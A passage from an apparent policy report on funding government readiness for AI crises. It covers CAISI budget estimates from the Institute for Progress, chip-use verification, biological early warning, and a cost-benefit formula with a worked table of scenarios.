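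This result is tentative. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. It assumed a generic competent government, so the scores do not describe Britain or the United States in particular. The two-point difference between biology and cyber is not meaningful, and the larger gap could shrink with more raters.

If the pattern holds, it matters for how governments divide their money. Britain's October package put most of its security funding into biology and cyber defence, where the pilot found existing institutions most useful. That could still be the right choice if those threats are more likely. But in some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so funding half of them might give a government much less than half the protection.

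The most widely useful capabilities involved coordination within government and with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead agency now for each type of crisis, which would cost very little. Their method does not set triggers or determine how much money to hold.

### What the Institute for Progress would fund

In May 2026 IFP estimated what CAISI would need to do the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, while its budget is about $15 million. The larger version would employ 184 people, at roughly $350,000 for each technical employee including overheads. By IFP's formula, only about $5.7 million would go on compute. At $3 an hour, that would buy 1.9 million chip-hours, which is plenty for many routine tests but leaves little for a sudden increase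 in work.

IFP also lists money that the administration could use without waiting for a new appropriation. About 70 percent of NIST's roughly $1.1 billion research account is flexible, although using it for CAISI would take money from other NIST research. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could lend CAISI staff or pay it for tests. Together, these sources come close to a ready-made reserve. Yet there was no sign of a large transfer to CAISI in the four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, so the lack of a fast legal route cannot fully explain the lack of money.

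In its August report on managing the pace of automated AI research, IFP called $84 million a minimum. It wanted CAISI to be able to sign contracts with AI companies, including ones that subsidize compute for their alignment teams. These subsidies could produce results quickly because the teams already exist, but CAISI would have to make sure companies did not cut their own spending on the same work.

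The report also proposes a consortium to develop ways of checking how companies and countries use their AI chips. It would fund technical teams, run prize competitions paid for largely by philanthropists, and provide test equipment. A suitable cluster of chips might cost tens of millions of dollars. Barely 50 people in the world work on such verification by some optimistic counts, so finding staff may be harder than buying the equipment. For biological threats, IFP wants $80 million a year for an early-warning system and steady funding for factories that can start making treatments at short notice.

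IFP suggests a different trigger for AI companies. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage them to move researchers and chips into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This could provide far more compute than a public reserve, and sooner. For now, IFP asks only for guidelines. A company with a rival close behind might well deny that it had crossed the threshold.

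### When readiness pays

Readiness is worth funding when *p* × *t* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the yearly chance of a shock, *t* is the years of delay saved, *h* is the harm per year of delay, and *c* is the yearly cost. The value of *h* should include only harm that faster research or testing would prevent. For example, if an attack is over in a day, a test that arrives six months sooner can prevent only later attacks of the same kind.

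This example uses IFP's $84 million as the cost, and the other numbers are invented. If the chance of a shock is 10 percent a year, each year of delay causes $2 billion of harm, and the arrangement shortens the delay by half a year, the expected benefit is $100 million a year. The next table varies these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance per year | Years saved | Harm per year of delay | Expected benefit | Worth $84 million? |
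|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 0.5 | $2 billion | $100 million | Just |
| Rarer shock | 2% | 0.5 | $2 billion | $20 million | No |
| Less time saved | 10% | 0.1 | $2 billion | $20 million | No |
| Greater harm | 10% | 0.5 | $20 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| All three halved | 5% | 0.25 | $1 billion | $12.5 million | No |
| All three doubled | 20% | 1 | $4 billion | $800 million | Yes |

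Halving all three inputs reduces the benefit to about a seventh of the cost, and doubling them raises it to more than nine times the cost. Nobody can estimate any of these inputs to within a factor of two for AI, so the formula cannot show whether $84 million is the right budget, but people who use it have to say which input they disagree about.

A single average also hides the effect of rare disasters. Suppose that small incidents have a 50 percent chance each year and cause $20 million of harm per year of delay, while a catastrophe has a 0.2 percent chance and causes $100 billion per year of delay. Saving half a year is then worth $5 million for the small incidents and $100 million for the catastrophe. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the event whose probability is hardest to estimate. If the chance of a catastrophe is actually 0.1 percent, the total benefit falls to $55 million, which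 is less than the spending costs.

The calculation undervalues a testing centre because it leaves out the useful work the centre would do in years without a shock. If that work were worth $60 million a year, the benefits of readiness would have to cover only the other $24 million. At the starting values for delay and harm, a 2.4 percent yearly chance of a shock would be enough. Unlike an idle reserve, which costs little until someone spends it, a centre can also find out which dangers are real, and this weakens the case for waiting.

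The cheapest measures are the easiest to justify. Choosing lead agencies, ranking spare proposals and vetting a few dozen experts might cost $3 million a year. If these steps shortened the delay by only a tenth of a year, they would break even at a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a shock in which each year of delay causes $2 billion of harm.
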